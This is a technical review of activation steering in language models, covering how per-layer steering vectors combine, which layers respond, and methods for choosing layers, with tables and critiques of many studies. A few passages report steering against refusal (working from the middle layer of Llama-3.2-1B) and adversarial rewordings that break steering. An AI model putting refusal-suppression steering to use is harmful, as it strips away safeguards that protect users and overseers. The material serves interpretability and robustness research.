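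In their derivation, each layer's vector depends only on the weight changes in that layer. It represents what that layer would contribute, excluding effects passed up from earlier layers, so adding the vectors at all layers should not count any effect twice. Training also adjusts all the adapters together, which should make their contributions compatible. The approximation ignores how the layers' changes interact at full strength.

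The three behaviours were answering through laboured analogies, writing in bullet points and using archaic language. A classifier judged whether each answer showed the behaviour, across all combinations of the three. The table gives the effective number of layers and the average success rate for the version that combines adapters best.

| Model | One layer | All layers | Effective number of layers |
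|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% | 7.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% | 20.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.5% | 35.4% | 11.1 |

Steering all layers instead of one helped a lot in Qwen, made little difference in Gemma and hurt performance in Mistral. Most of the loss in Mistral came from analogies, which fell from 16.6 per cent to 0.3 per cent. None of these runs collapsed as all-layer CAA did, which suggests that vectors do less damage in combination when they are designed to work together. But the single-layer runs used adapters trained at one layer, while the all-layer runs used adapters trained at all layers, so the differences in results may not be due only to the number of layers steered.

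The last column measures how widely the steering is spread:

$$P = \frac{1}{\sum_\ell p_\ell^2}, \qquad p_\ell = \frac{\|v_\ell\|^2}{\sum_r \|v_r\|^2}$$

If the vectors have equal length at $K$ layers and zero length elsewhere, $P$ equals $K$. Qwen, which gained the most, had its steering concentrated in the fewest layers. But Gemma had the widest spread and still did slightly better than with one layer, so these three models don't establish a pattern. $P$ is also calculated from raw lengths, and using doses instead could rank the models differently.

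### Comparisons by other teams

Activation Transport has had the most testing by people who did not develop it. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues confirmed that sequential fitting helps Mean-AcT, although they were promoting a rival method. Kunda and colleagues tested five existing methods on their three behaviours, and Linear-AcT had the highest average, at 30.3 per cent against 27.4 for CAA. Their own vectors reached 46.4 per cent, but had the advantage of adapters trained on about 10,000 examples per behaviour. They used every method at a single layer, so their result supports Linear-AcT's maps but does not show whether fitting layers in sequence helps.

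The DSAS experiments include LinEAS, but the two papers share authors. For GER-steer, PID Steering, GEMS, feature flow, CorrSteer and First-Order Steering, the evidence seems to come only from the researchers who proposed them.

No one seems to have compared native vectors, increments and sequentially fitted vectors on equal terms. Researchers could compute all three from the same examples, steer the same layers with each, and adjust the multipliers until each set causes a propagated shift of the same length after the last steered layer. Any remaining difference in behaviour would come from how the methods combine the layers, not from the size of the shift.

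## Which layers respond to steering

Most researchers still steer at one layer. They usually choose it with a layer sweep, in which they steer at each layer in turn and keep the one with the largest effect. For behaviours such as flattery and refusal, the most effective layers are mostly a little before the middle of the network. For one-word factual answers, however, Billa (2026) found in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* that steering in the middle did nothing and only steering at layers close to the output worked.

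### Layer sweeps

Panickssery and colleagues chose layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat after testing seven behaviours on 50 held-out multiple-choice questions each, with multipliers of 1 and −1. In the 13B model, the best layer was usually 14 or 15.

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extended the sweep to the 70B model, but only for refusal. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) steered Llama 3 and averaged the results over personality traits and safety-related behaviours such as honesty. Raj repeated the tests of the original seven behaviours in four models. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) steered emotions in models that take text, sound and images.

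In the table, depth runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.

| Study | Model | Concept | Best layer | Depth | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | Seven behaviours | 13 | 0.42 | Multiplier of ±1 |
| | Llama 2 13B Chat | Seven behaviours | 14 or 15 | 0.36–0.38 | Multiplier of ±1 |
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat, three sizes | Refusal | varies with size | about 0.4 | Fixed multiplier |
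| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Average of several traits | 15 | 0.48 | Multiplier of ±1 |
| | Llama 3 70B Instruct | Average of several traits | 29 | 0.37 | Multiplier of ±1 |
| Raj | Llama 2 7B Chat | Seven behaviours | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 | ±1, then up to ±2 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Seven behaviours | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 | ±1, then up to ±2 |
| | Mistral 7B Instruct | Seven behaviours | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 | ±1, then up to ±2 |
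| | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Seven behaviours | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 | ±1, then up to ±2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Emotion | 20 | 0.74 | 12% of activation length |
| Billa | Gemma-2-2B | One-word answers | 22–24 | 0.88–0.96 | Raw difference of means |

In the behaviour sweeps, Llama and Mistral respond best at relative depths between 0.35 and 0.52, while Qwen2.5 responds best at later layers. Raj used the same questions and procedure for all four models, so the difference must come from the models. Qwen2.5's later response may not extend to every Qwen model. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) steered open-ended answers in a Qwen model with at least 31 layers, and the best layers for three behaviours were 14 to 18, a relative depth of at most 0.6.

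*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found a much less regular pattern. The best layer for refusal was 20 in Qwen, 10 in Llama and 8 in Mistral, while for toxicity it was 10, 20 and 21 respectively. But the study ranked layers by the share of inputs that steering moved the wrong way. In six of its twelve combinations of task and model, steering moved at least half the inputs the wrong way even at the best layer, so which layer ranked best means little in those cases.

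The best layer for a whole dataset can also be wrong for individual questions. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (*Where to Steer*, 2026) found the best layer for each question in 13 multiple-choice datasets. That layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the dataset's best layer in Llama 2 7B Chat, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Steering each question at its own best layer increased the effect by 55 per cent in Llama and 86 per cent in Qwen. These gains are upper limits, because the researchers used each question's own results to pick its layer.

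### What a fixed multiplier favours

A sweep with native vectors and a fixed multiplier favours layers where the two sets of examples differ a lot, because those layers get a higher dose. For example, if a multiplier of 1 gives a dose of 10 per cent at layer 8 and 25 per cent at layer 13, layer 8 might do as well as layer 13 at an equal dose.

Hao and colleagues chose their multipliers of ±1 arbitrarily, expecting the pattern to hold at other reasonable strengths. Raj first scanned every layer at ±1, then tried nine multipliers between −2 and 2 at the nine layers around the best one. This method compares neighbouring layers more fairly, but it would still miss a layer that is far from the first scan's best layer or that needs a multiplier of 3.

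Raj's tests at equal doses suggest that dose alone does not explain the middle peak. Raj added vectors 20 per cent as long as the activations at seven depths, and measured how much the other behaviours changed when one was steered. The average change was about 0.036 at a depth of 0.42, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns side effects and pools all four models. Wang and colleagues also used equal doses, and their best layers were at depths of 0.48 to 0.74 across three models.

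Dose also complicates the claim that larger models are harder to steer. Ali and colleagues fitted this curve to the peak effect on refusal, where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions:

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

The fitted curve gives a peak effect of about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points, so its good fit is not evidence that its shape is right. Hao and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B reached the same peak effect as the 8B model but needed a higher steering strength. Steering in the intended direction kept improving up to a multiplier of about 6 in the larger model and 2 in the smaller. If Llama 2 behaves similarly, the larger models in the refusal sweep may have been steered too weakly.

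### Late layers and one-word answers

Billa's main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and five kinds of prompt with single-token answers: sums, sequences such as the days of the week, geography, word changes such as opposites and plurals, and analogies. For each kind, Billa picked one target answer, such as "9" for sums. The steering vector was the difference of means between prompts with that answer and the rest. Billa then added it to the other prompts and measured how much the probability of the target rose.

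To predict where this would work, Billa used the logit lens:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{\text{number of prompts where the lens ranks the correct token first at layer } \ell}{\text{number of prompts}}$$

This accuracy is zero for all five kinds of prompt up to layer 15, then rises sharply, mostly between layers 18 and 24. The table compares steering at the layer where accuracy peaks with steering at layer 13.

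| Prompts | Peak accuracy | Peak layer | Rise in target probability there | Rise at layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.71 | 24 | 0.157 | 0.000 |
| Sums | 0.69 | 23 | 0.239 | 0.006 |
| Word changes | 0.51 | 24 | 0.386 | 0.000 |
| Analogies | 0.45 | 24 | 0.191 | 0.000 |
| Geography | 0.28 | 25 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

Choosing the layer with the highest accuracy fails for geography, because accuracy peaks at the last layer, where the steering vector has almost no effect. Steering works at layer 22, and excluding the last layer from the choice avoids the mistake.

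The pattern is better supported than the sizes of the effects. Another comparison in the same paper gives a rise of 0.350 for sequences at layer 24, more than twice the figure above. Some vectors also come from very few examples. Only three analogies had the target answer "dark", four word changes had "thin" and ten sequences had "November", while 74 sums had "9".

A separate demonstration used a steering vector built from 20 prompts about Paris and 20 about London. Applied at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the vector made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Applied at layer 13, it did not change the continuation. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering worked at layer 13 but not at layer 8.

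### Three regimes

Billa also trained a small neural network at each layer to correct the activation before the output step. Comparing its accuracy with that of the plain logit lens gives three regimes:

| Trained network | Logit lens | Billa's interpretation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model does not represent the answer yet | No method works |
| High | Low | The answer is present in nonlinear form | A difference of means fails, but other methods might work |
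| High | High | The answer lines up with the output | A difference of means works |

The middle regime is doubtful. For sequences, the trained network gets more than half of the answers right at layer 1, but the network may be working out the answer itself, since it only has to learn that "Thursday" follows "Wednesday". A gap between the two accuracies also does not prove that the answer has a nonlinear form. When Billa replaced the plain logit lens with a tuned lens, which makes only a linear correction, accuracy on geography at layer 22 rose from 26 to 70 per cent. Much of the answer was in linear form, but in a different direction from the one the output uses. This is semantic drift, and it requires a converted vector rather than a nonlinear method.

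The tuned lens was nevertheless a worse guide to which layer to steer. The plain lens identified the best steering layer, or one almost as good, for four of the five kinds of prompt, while the tuned lens did so only for geography. Steering adds a vector without a learned correction, so the plain lens, which also has none, more closely matches what happens to that vector near the output.

### How well logit-lens accuracy predicts steering

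Across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between logit-lens accuracy and the steering effect ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 for the five kinds of prompt, and was 0.78 for all five together. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.93.

Both quantities rise with depth, so they could be correlated even if neither affected the other. After Billa controlled for layer number, the combined correlation was 0.51, and the one for geography, 0.37, was no longer significant. These are ordinary correlations, so the size of the drop is approximate. But the control removes only a straight-line trend. Logit-lens accuracy stays at zero for most of the network and then jumps, and two unrelated quantities that both jumped at layer 18 would still be strongly correlated after this adjustment. The correlation also stays positive among layers with accuracy above zero, which is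 more persuasive because layer number alone does not separate good layers from bad ones there.

Billa also tested which concepts can be steered at all, using 24 pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", with matching prompt templates. The rank correlation between peak accuracy and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Many concepts scored close to zero on both measures, which raises the correlation. Among concepts with accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed at 0.84 or more in the other three models.

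Billa's explanation is that the remaining computation is roughly linear, so a vector's effect depends on which tokens the output step ranks highest when applied to the vector itself. For continents, the target token ranks third out of about 256,000. For parity (whether a number is odd or even), it ranks below 13,000th, and steering fails even though the logit lens gives the right answer for about a quarter of the prompts.

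The parity vector's short length may contribute to that failure. It has length 14, compared with 113 for the continent vector, and Billa added both without rescaling. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that features from a sparse autoencoder had little steering effect at layer 24 of the same model, and attributes this to the large activations there, which have a length of about 188. Many of Billa's vectors are more than half that length, which would explain why they succeed so late in the network, while the parity vector is less than a tenth of it.

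It is less certain that steering failed for gender. Billa writes that steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012 because it was already about 0.4. But that leaves plenty of room for an increase, and the paper's list of results puts the increase at 0.151, one of the largest for any concept.

All of these tests require the correct answer to be a single token. Billa suggests applying the measure to each generated token, or only to the first token of a longer answer, but has not tested either systematically.

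### Readable and steerable layers

A concept is readable at a layer if a classifier can detect it there, and steerable if changing it there changes the output. Billa found that a trained linear probe was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best steering layer. For sums, the increases were much closer, at 0.113 and 0.130.

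The probe's 93 per cent score may be less impressive than it sounds. If its task was to tell prompts with the target answer from the rest, always answering "no" would be right for 98 per cent of the sequences, 90 per cent of the geography prompts and 88 per cent of the sums. Billa argues that a probe with 2,304 inputs can separate any two groups, but this does not explain good results on held-out prompts, which Billa used to score the probe. The probe could also be relying on the words of the prompt, since it can learn that "Mexico" goes with "Spanish" at layers well before the model has computed its answer.

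Other studies found the same gap with different probes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measured how well probes work at ten depths. On 4,000 factual questions, probe quality in Llama and Qwen stayed within 0.01 of its maximum from three eighths of the depth onwards, so it can't be used to identify one layer to steer. *Stories in Space* chose its steering layer because probes worked well there, but the effect of steering at that single layer faded within a few layers.

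In the three models Wang and colleagues tested, the best layer for probing ranged from a depth of 0.29 to the last layer, a much wider range than for steering. They report that steering in the right zone is 26 times as strong as steering at the best probing layer, but this compares four layers steered together with one steered alone. In the same experiment on joy, steering layer 18 alone raised the emotion score by 0.152, about seven times the 0.021 from layer 27, the best layer for probing. The experiment used only 30 prompts, and the confidence intervals for both figures include zero.

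The layer where a probe does best is sometimes a good place to steer. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) steered two speech models. For speaker gender in Whisper, the probe did best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23, and the two rankings of layers were unrelated. For speaker age in HuBERT, the probe did best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12, and the rankings agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.64). How researchers read the activations also affects which layer looks best. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, the separation between the two sets of examples usually peaked near the best steering layer when researchers averaged activations over the whole response. When they used only the last token, it peaked at layers 24 to 30 of the Qwen model for the three behaviours that steered best at layers 14 to 18.

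A probe can be accurate using directions that have little effect on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested this by restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later layers. Their median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, but steering with them worked much better. The gap between probing and steering is therefore partly due to the choice of direction, and a better-chosen vector may still work at some layers where ordinary probes steer badly.

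### Why both results can be right

The usual explanation is that steering a broad behaviour requires processing by later layers, while steering towards a particular next word only requires a vector that aligns with that word's output direction. A vector added near the end raises the scores of much the same tokens at every position in the text. This is enough to make "Paris" more likely, since raising its logit by 3 increases its probability from 1 per cent to 17 per cent. Flattery requires different words in every sentence, and too few layers remain after a late vector is added to compute which words fit.

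However, most of the behaviour sweeps also measured a single token, the answer letter. The important difference may be whether the target token stays the same. In Billa's experiments, the target is always "9" or always "Paris". In a balanced multiple-choice dataset, the two letters largely cancel in the steering vector, so near the output the vector favours neither. It has to act while the model is still choosing between the options, so that later layers can turn the choice into the matching letter for that question. This would explain why the effect of steering in Llama 2 drops so steeply around layer 17.

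A researcher could test this explanation by making a vector from questions where the matching answer is always "A". If the explanation is right, this vector should work at late layers on new questions where "A" is the matching answer, and have the opposite effect where "B" is.

Refusal in free text should respond in both places, because refusals tend to open with the same few words. This fits Billa's demonstration on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers. Steering against refusal worked from layer 8, the middle of the network, through to the last layer. (Billa measured how well the two groups of prompts separate here, so this demonstration does not test the logit-lens measure.)

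Steering facts at the middle layers fails for less obvious reasons, since a vector added at layer 13 can stay in the residual stream until layer 22. The vector may fail because it points in the layer 13 direction, which the output does not use. The prompt still contains the word "England", so attention can bring "London" to the final position after the researcher has added the vector. The multiplier may also be too small, because activations grow between the two layers. Testing larger multipliers at layer 13, and a vector converted to the layer 22 direction, would help separate these causes.

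### Image positions

In models that process images, the best layer also depends on the token position. In *Line of Sight*, steering at the image positions had less effect in deeper layers, apparently because the model had already passed the information on. The experiment used 50 random pairs of image classes in LLaVA-NeXT 7B, and each steering vector was the difference between the mean activations of the two classes in a pair. When the researchers steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, replacing the hay with pizza but keeping the outdoor setting.

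Linear probes could still identify the image class well from the image positions in later layers, but nothing later in the model seems to depend on that information.

The evidence for this is that the model's descriptions stayed coherent when the researchers erased the image positions at a late layer. But coherence mainly measures whether text is fluent and grammatical, and a model that had lost the image could still fluently describe something else. Checking whether the descriptions still matched the images would be a stronger test.

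Steering can work at text positions in layers that are too late for steering at image positions. Wang and colleagues added their vectors at the end of the prompt and at each new token, and their best layers were at or beyond the middle of the network.

### Whether the best layer stays the same

A layer chosen by a sweep usually works on new questions of the same kind. Raj selected 109 combinations of layer and multiplier and then kept them fixed. Their average effect was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on held-out questions.

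Rewording the questions used to make a steering vector can greatly change which layer is best to steer. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, reworded these questions with three automated attacks that swap words for near-synonyms or alter individual characters. They then rebuilt the vectors, reran an automatic layer selector, and tried every layer to find the true best one. The table shows the results for difference-of-means vectors in Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, averaged over the three attacks.

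| Dataset | Shift in selected layer | Selector's error, original wording | Selector's error, reworded | Smallest possible shift in best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a religion | 0.7 | 1 | 8.7 | 7 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.0 | 1 | 15.0 | 11 |
| Self-improvement | 5.0 | 2 | 17.0 | 10 |

The last column is calculated from the other three. For conscientiousness, the selector's choice started one layer from the best layer, moved three layers, and ended up 15 layers away, so the best layer must have moved by at least 11.

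These rewordings are harsher than ordinary variation because the attacks search for changes that make steering fail. The best layer is also an unstable measure, because if ten layers have almost the same effect, a tiny change can move the maximum from one end of the range to the other. Rewording adds to this problem by weakening steering, which leaves smaller differences between layers. Reporting all the layers that achieve, for example, at least 90 per cent of the largest effect would show whether the useful range has moved or only its highest point.

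Steering results also depend on how researchers measure the behaviour. Raj steered open-ended answers using layers and multipliers chosen on multiple-choice questions, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 4. The average sycophancy score moved as expected, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up, but steering hallucination in either direction raised its score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Hao and colleagues found no clear effect when they moved from multiple-choice questions to more realistic prompts. Neither study repeated the layer sweep on open-ended answers, so a different layer might have worked better.

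Which layers respond also depends on the kind of vector. The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained to improve mathematical reasoning worked about equally well at most layers, and even the last layer's vector had a clear effect.

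## Choosing layers without testing each one

A layer sweep tests one layer at a time, so a model with 32 layers needs 32 tests. Steering several layers together can have a larger effect, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly. The number of ways to choose three layers out of 32 is

$$\binom{32}{3} = \frac{32 \times 31 \times 30}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 4{,}960$$

and choosing five gives 201,376. Testing every set of three on 200 questions would take 992,000 runs of the model, compared with 6,400 for a sweep of single layers.

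Most layer-selection methods avoid these tests by scoring each layer from the activations already recorded to make the steering vectors. The researcher then steers the layers with the highest scores. This takes almost no extra compute, but it works only if the score predicts where steering has an effect.

### Separation and agreement

An early method, from *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), ranks layers by probe accuracy and steers the top few. *REAL* instead trains an autoencoder on each layer or attention head, and scores that layer or head by how well the autoencoder's codes distinguish answers that show the behaviour from answers that violate it. Both methods assume that a model uses a concept in the same places where a classifier can detect it, but the layer sweeps show that this is often wrong.

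Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, combine separation with a second measure, the agreement between individual examples:

$$S_\ell = D_\ell + C_\ell, \qquad D_\ell = \frac{B_\ell}{B_\ell + W_\ell}, \qquad C_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(d_{\ell,i},\, v_\ell)$$

$D_\ell$ measures how well the two sets of examples separate along the steering vector. $B_\ell$ is the variance due to the distance between their means, and $W_\ell$ is the variance within the sets, so $D_\ell$ is close to 1 when the sets barely overlap. $C_\ell$ is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. LayerNavigator rescales every entry of the activations to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before computing $D_\ell$ and $C_\ell$.

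Braun and colleagues found that both measures predicted how well steering worked, but they compared datasets at a single layer. LayerNavigator needs the same relationship to hold between layers for a single dataset. The answer-letter confound can also lower $C_\ell$ at some layers, even when it cancels out of the steering vector.

### The spread of the differences

In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen and colleagues score a layer by how widely its individual differences spread out. They treat each difference as a point, link the points into the tree with the smallest total length (the minimum spanning tree), and use that length as the score. Moving all the points by the same amount in the same direction doesn't change this length, so the score doesn't depend on the average difference, which is the steering vector.

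An example with five pairs shows how LayerNavigator and TopoSteer can disagree. Suppose the two activations in each pair lie on opposite sides of zero, so a difference of (5, 0) comes from activations of (2.5, 0) and (−2.5, 0).

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (4, 0), (5, 0), (3, 0), (4, 1), (4, −1) | (4, 0), (7, 0), (1, 0), (4, 3), (4, −3) |
| Steering vector | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
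| Separation, $D$ | 4/4.1 = 0.98 | 4/4.9 = 0.82 |
| Agreement, $C$ | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| LayerNavigator score | 1.96 | 1.74 |
| TopoSteer score | 4 links of length 1 = 4 | 4 links of length 3 = 12 |

LayerNavigator ranks layer A higher, and TopoSteer ranks layer B higher. (The table leaves out the rescaling step that both methods use. With it, the TopoSteer scores are 7.3 and 9.0, and the rankings don't change.) Nguyen and colleagues prove a general version of this disagreement for the separation term. If the means stay fixed and the variation between examples grows, TopoSteer's score rises and $D$ falls.

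It isn't obvious why a wide spread should be good. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a selector should consider how well one vector represents all the individual differences, but the average represents them worse when they are widely spread. They acknowledge this problem for differences that form two separate groups, and their method warns of it by reporting the share of the total length that comes from the longest link.

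A wide spread may instead indicate how much the model has processed the answer. After rescaling, if an entry has variance $w$ within each set and correlation $\rho$ between the two activations in a pair, the difference between them has variance $2w(1-\rho)$ in that entry. The score is therefore high where the two activations are weakly correlated. In Llama-8B, the "Yes" and "No" groups of differences start as tight clusters and widen with depth as the model combines the answer with the question. A long tree could simply mark the layers where this has happened.

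Neither score uses any information about later layers. Two models with identical activations up to and including a given layer would get the same scores at that layer, even if the concept affected later computation in only one of them.

### Opposite signs and eye movements

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use a simpler geometric test. They compute a difference of means at every layer and choose the one with the highest average cosine similarity to the others as a common direction $\hat{g}$. They then steer only the layers where the means of the two sets have opposite signs along it:

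$$(\mu_\ell^{+} \cdot \hat{g})\,(\mu_\ell^{-} \cdot \hat{g}) < 0$$

This makes the result depend on where zero is, so an offset shared by all activations can decide it. A layer with means at 10 and 4 fails the test, while a layer with means at 0.1 and −0.1 passes, even though the first separates the sets far better.

The test also assumes that the concept keeps roughly the same direction across layers. In the earlier toy model, the native vector turned from (2, −1, 0) to (1, 2, 0). If $\hat{g}$ points along the first vector, the two means at the later layer have the same projection onto it, so the test rejects that layer even though the concept is present and could be steered with that layer's native vector.

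*CogSteer* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the model's internal state for each word at each layer to a single number and correlates it with measures of human eye movement, such as how long a reader looks at the word. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, the correlation peaked in the middle third of the layers, with a second peak in the last third.

This result doesn't distinguish between behaviours, because the eye-movement data don't cover flattery or refusal. It narrows the search to the middle third of the layers, which Wang and colleagues still test on validation data. They intervene by training small added modules or changing the attention values, so their results are weak evidence about difference-of-means vectors. The middle third is a reasonable first guess for the Llama behaviour sweeps, but it would miss the best layers in Qwen2.5 and the best layers for one-word answers.

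### Testing the selectors against each other

Nguyen and colleagues compared selectors on their six personality traits, such as conscientiousness and self-awareness, with 100 held-out yes-or-no questions for each. They tested Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion. Every selector used the same native vectors with a multiplier of 1. The random baseline drew layers only from the middle third, which makes it harder to beat.

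The table gives the average probability of the matching answer, in per cent, when steering one layer and then three layers at once.

| Model | Unsteered | Separation only | Random | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 72.8 → 77.0 | 70.5 → 73.4 | 73.8 → 75.1 | 72.8 → 80.5 | 72.8 → 77.4 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 79.7 → 84.1 | 80.0 → 85.8 | 81.3 → 86.4 | 83.4 → 85.9 | 82.7 → 84.7 |
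| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 61.1 → 56.4 | 63.9 → 61.6 | 64.3 → 66.2 | 64.9 → 61.1 | 71.8 → 79.7 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.9 → 85.6 | 85.6 → 85.2 | 85.6 → 85.0 | 85.8 → 85.9 | 85.7 → 85.4 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 82.8 → 81.9 | 83.1 → 82.9 | 83.4 → 81.8 | 83.2 → 83.7 | 83.2 → 83.6 |

The last column is a variant that scales every difference to length 1 before building the tree.

In Llama-8B, a random middle layer gives about 40 per cent of the improvement from TopoSteer's layer. In Qwen-7B, all the selectors score within a point of one another. With 100 questions per trait and a single random draw of layers, gaps of about a point could easily be due to chance.

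Nguyen and colleagues report 15 comparisons between TopoSteer and LayerNavigator, covering one, two and three layers in each model. TopoSteer's unit-length variant won 10, tied one and lost four. Its main score won seven, tied one and lost seven, and averaged 78.9 per cent across all 15, compared with 78.8 for LayerNavigator and 77.5 for random layers.

The unit-length variant averaged 81.5 per cent, but nearly all of its lead over LayerNavigator comes from Qwen-3B. In the other four models, the lead was about half a point. Because the variant doesn't use the lengths of the differences, it gives higher scores to layers where the differences point in different directions, which is almost the opposite of LayerNavigator's agreement term.

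Qwen-3B has 36 layers, and the unit-length variant selected the last one for all six traits. A vector added after the final block can only affect the token scores, so it should shift the balance between "Yes" and "No" by roughly the same amount for every question. If the unsteered model leans too far towards one answer, this shift improves the average result on a balanced dataset. The improvement could therefore come from correcting that bias, with little effect on the trait. One could test this by reporting results separately for questions where the matching answer is "Yes" and questions where it is "No".

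Separation alone did worse than random layers in 10 of the 15 comparisons. But Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, report that separation reliably found the best layer on five multiple-choice datasets in Gemma-2-9B-IT. Their measure, $d'$, is the distance between the two means along the steering vector divided by the spread. For sets of equal size,

$$D = \frac{d'^2}{d'^2 + 4}$$

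so $D$ and $d'$ rank layers in the same order if researchers compute them from the same activations. LayerNavigator's rescaling could change the order, and Gemma may also differ from Llama and Qwen. Separation can evidently be a good guide in one model without being a good guide in general.

The choice of layers can still matter a great deal. For conscientiousness in Qwen-3B, steering at the three layers selected by LayerNavigator (21 to 23) lowered the probability of the matching answer from 69 to 52 per cent, while steering at layers 33 to 35 raised it to 85. Nguyen and colleagues also tried many combinations of geometric score, distance measure and number of layers, and picked the best in hindsight. The best combination matched or beat LayerNavigator for 29 of 30 pairs of model and trait, by four points on average. In Qwen-7B, where the ordinary selectors barely improved on no steering,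 the best combinations averaged 90 per cent, mostly with five layers. But the best score differed from case to case, so researchers could not have known in advance which to use.

None of these comparisons match the dose across layers, so a selector can also score higher by choosing layers where the native vector happens to have a suitable length.

### Steering all the layers at once or one after another

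The scores come from the unsteered model, but steering one layer changes the activations at later ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested a sequential version in which they steered the highest-scoring layer, ran all the examples again with that vector in place, recomputed the vectors and scores, and chose the next layer.

This didn't help overall. With two or three layers, TopoSteer's main score did worse in eight of ten comparisons, and its average over all ten fell by 0.4 points. LayerNavigator's average hardly changed. Choosing layers by class separation still usually did worse than choosing them at random.

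This may be because they ran both sets of examples through the steered model when recomputing the vectors. Both sets received the same added vector, so subtracting one set's activations from the other's removes it. The new steering vector differs from the old one only to the extent that later blocks respond differently to the two sets. Activation Transport avoids this cancellation by steering only the source examples, while the sequential version of TopoSteer can add the same contrast again.

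### Choosing layers for each question

The best layer varies between questions, so Gadgil and colleagues trained a predictor to choose it. Their method, Where to Steer (W2S), works as follows:

1. Steer each training question at every layer and record which layer works best.
2. Turn the text of each question into a vector, using a separate embedding model.
3. Train a small neural network to predict the best layer from that vector.
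4. For a new question, steer at the predicted layer.

W2S still tests every layer on the training questions so that it doesn't have to test them all on new ones. Each of the 13 datasets has 400 training questions, and the researchers measured the effect at six nonzero multipliers, so a model with 32 layers needs 76,800 steered runs per dataset. Training the network then takes less than a minute, and using it adds less than a second per question.

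Gadgil and colleagues measured how much the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities grows for each unit of the multiplier. With CAA vectors, choosing a layer for each question raised this slope from 1.26 to 1.50 in Llama 2 7B Chat and from 1.49 to 1.68 in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The share of questions that moved in the intended direction rose from 75 to 85 per cent in Llama and from 83 to 85 per cent in Qwen. The slopes rose by 19 and 12 per cent, a modest part of the 55 and 86 per cent that choosing the best layer for each question in hindsight would have given.

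Predicting a separate vector for each question helped more than predicting a layer. An existing method that does this at one fixed layer reached a slope of 2.10 in Llama and 1.89 in Qwen. Adding W2S to choose the layer raised these to 2.36 and 2.07, so choosing the layer is useful even with a better vector.

W2S also did better on average when the researchers added text encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the prompts. It usually helped on longer answers about truthfulness and safety, but these results are less certain. The reported truthfulness scores for CAA are the same for both models (0.715 and 0.830), which looks like a copying error.

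In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) extended the idea to several layers. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B on yes-or-no questions about six traits, trying all 4,960 sets of three layers on each test question. Their predictor, W2S-Multi, learns from the effect of steering each layer separately on 200 training questions per trait, which takes 6,400 runs. It then ranks the layers for each new question.

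They also tested how much of the benefit comes from just predicting the answer. In their control, a classifier predicts from the question whether the matching answer is "Yes" or "No", and the method then steers one of two fixed sets of three layers. The figures below show the percentage-point rise in the probability of the matching answer, averaged over the six traits. The figures include only questions where the unsteered model gave that answer less than a 99 per cent chance.

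| How the three layers were chosen | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator, same layers for every question | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| Best fixed set on the training questions | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Two fixed sets, chosen by the predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Predicted separately for each question | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Best set for each question, in hindsight | 32.5 | 21.7 |

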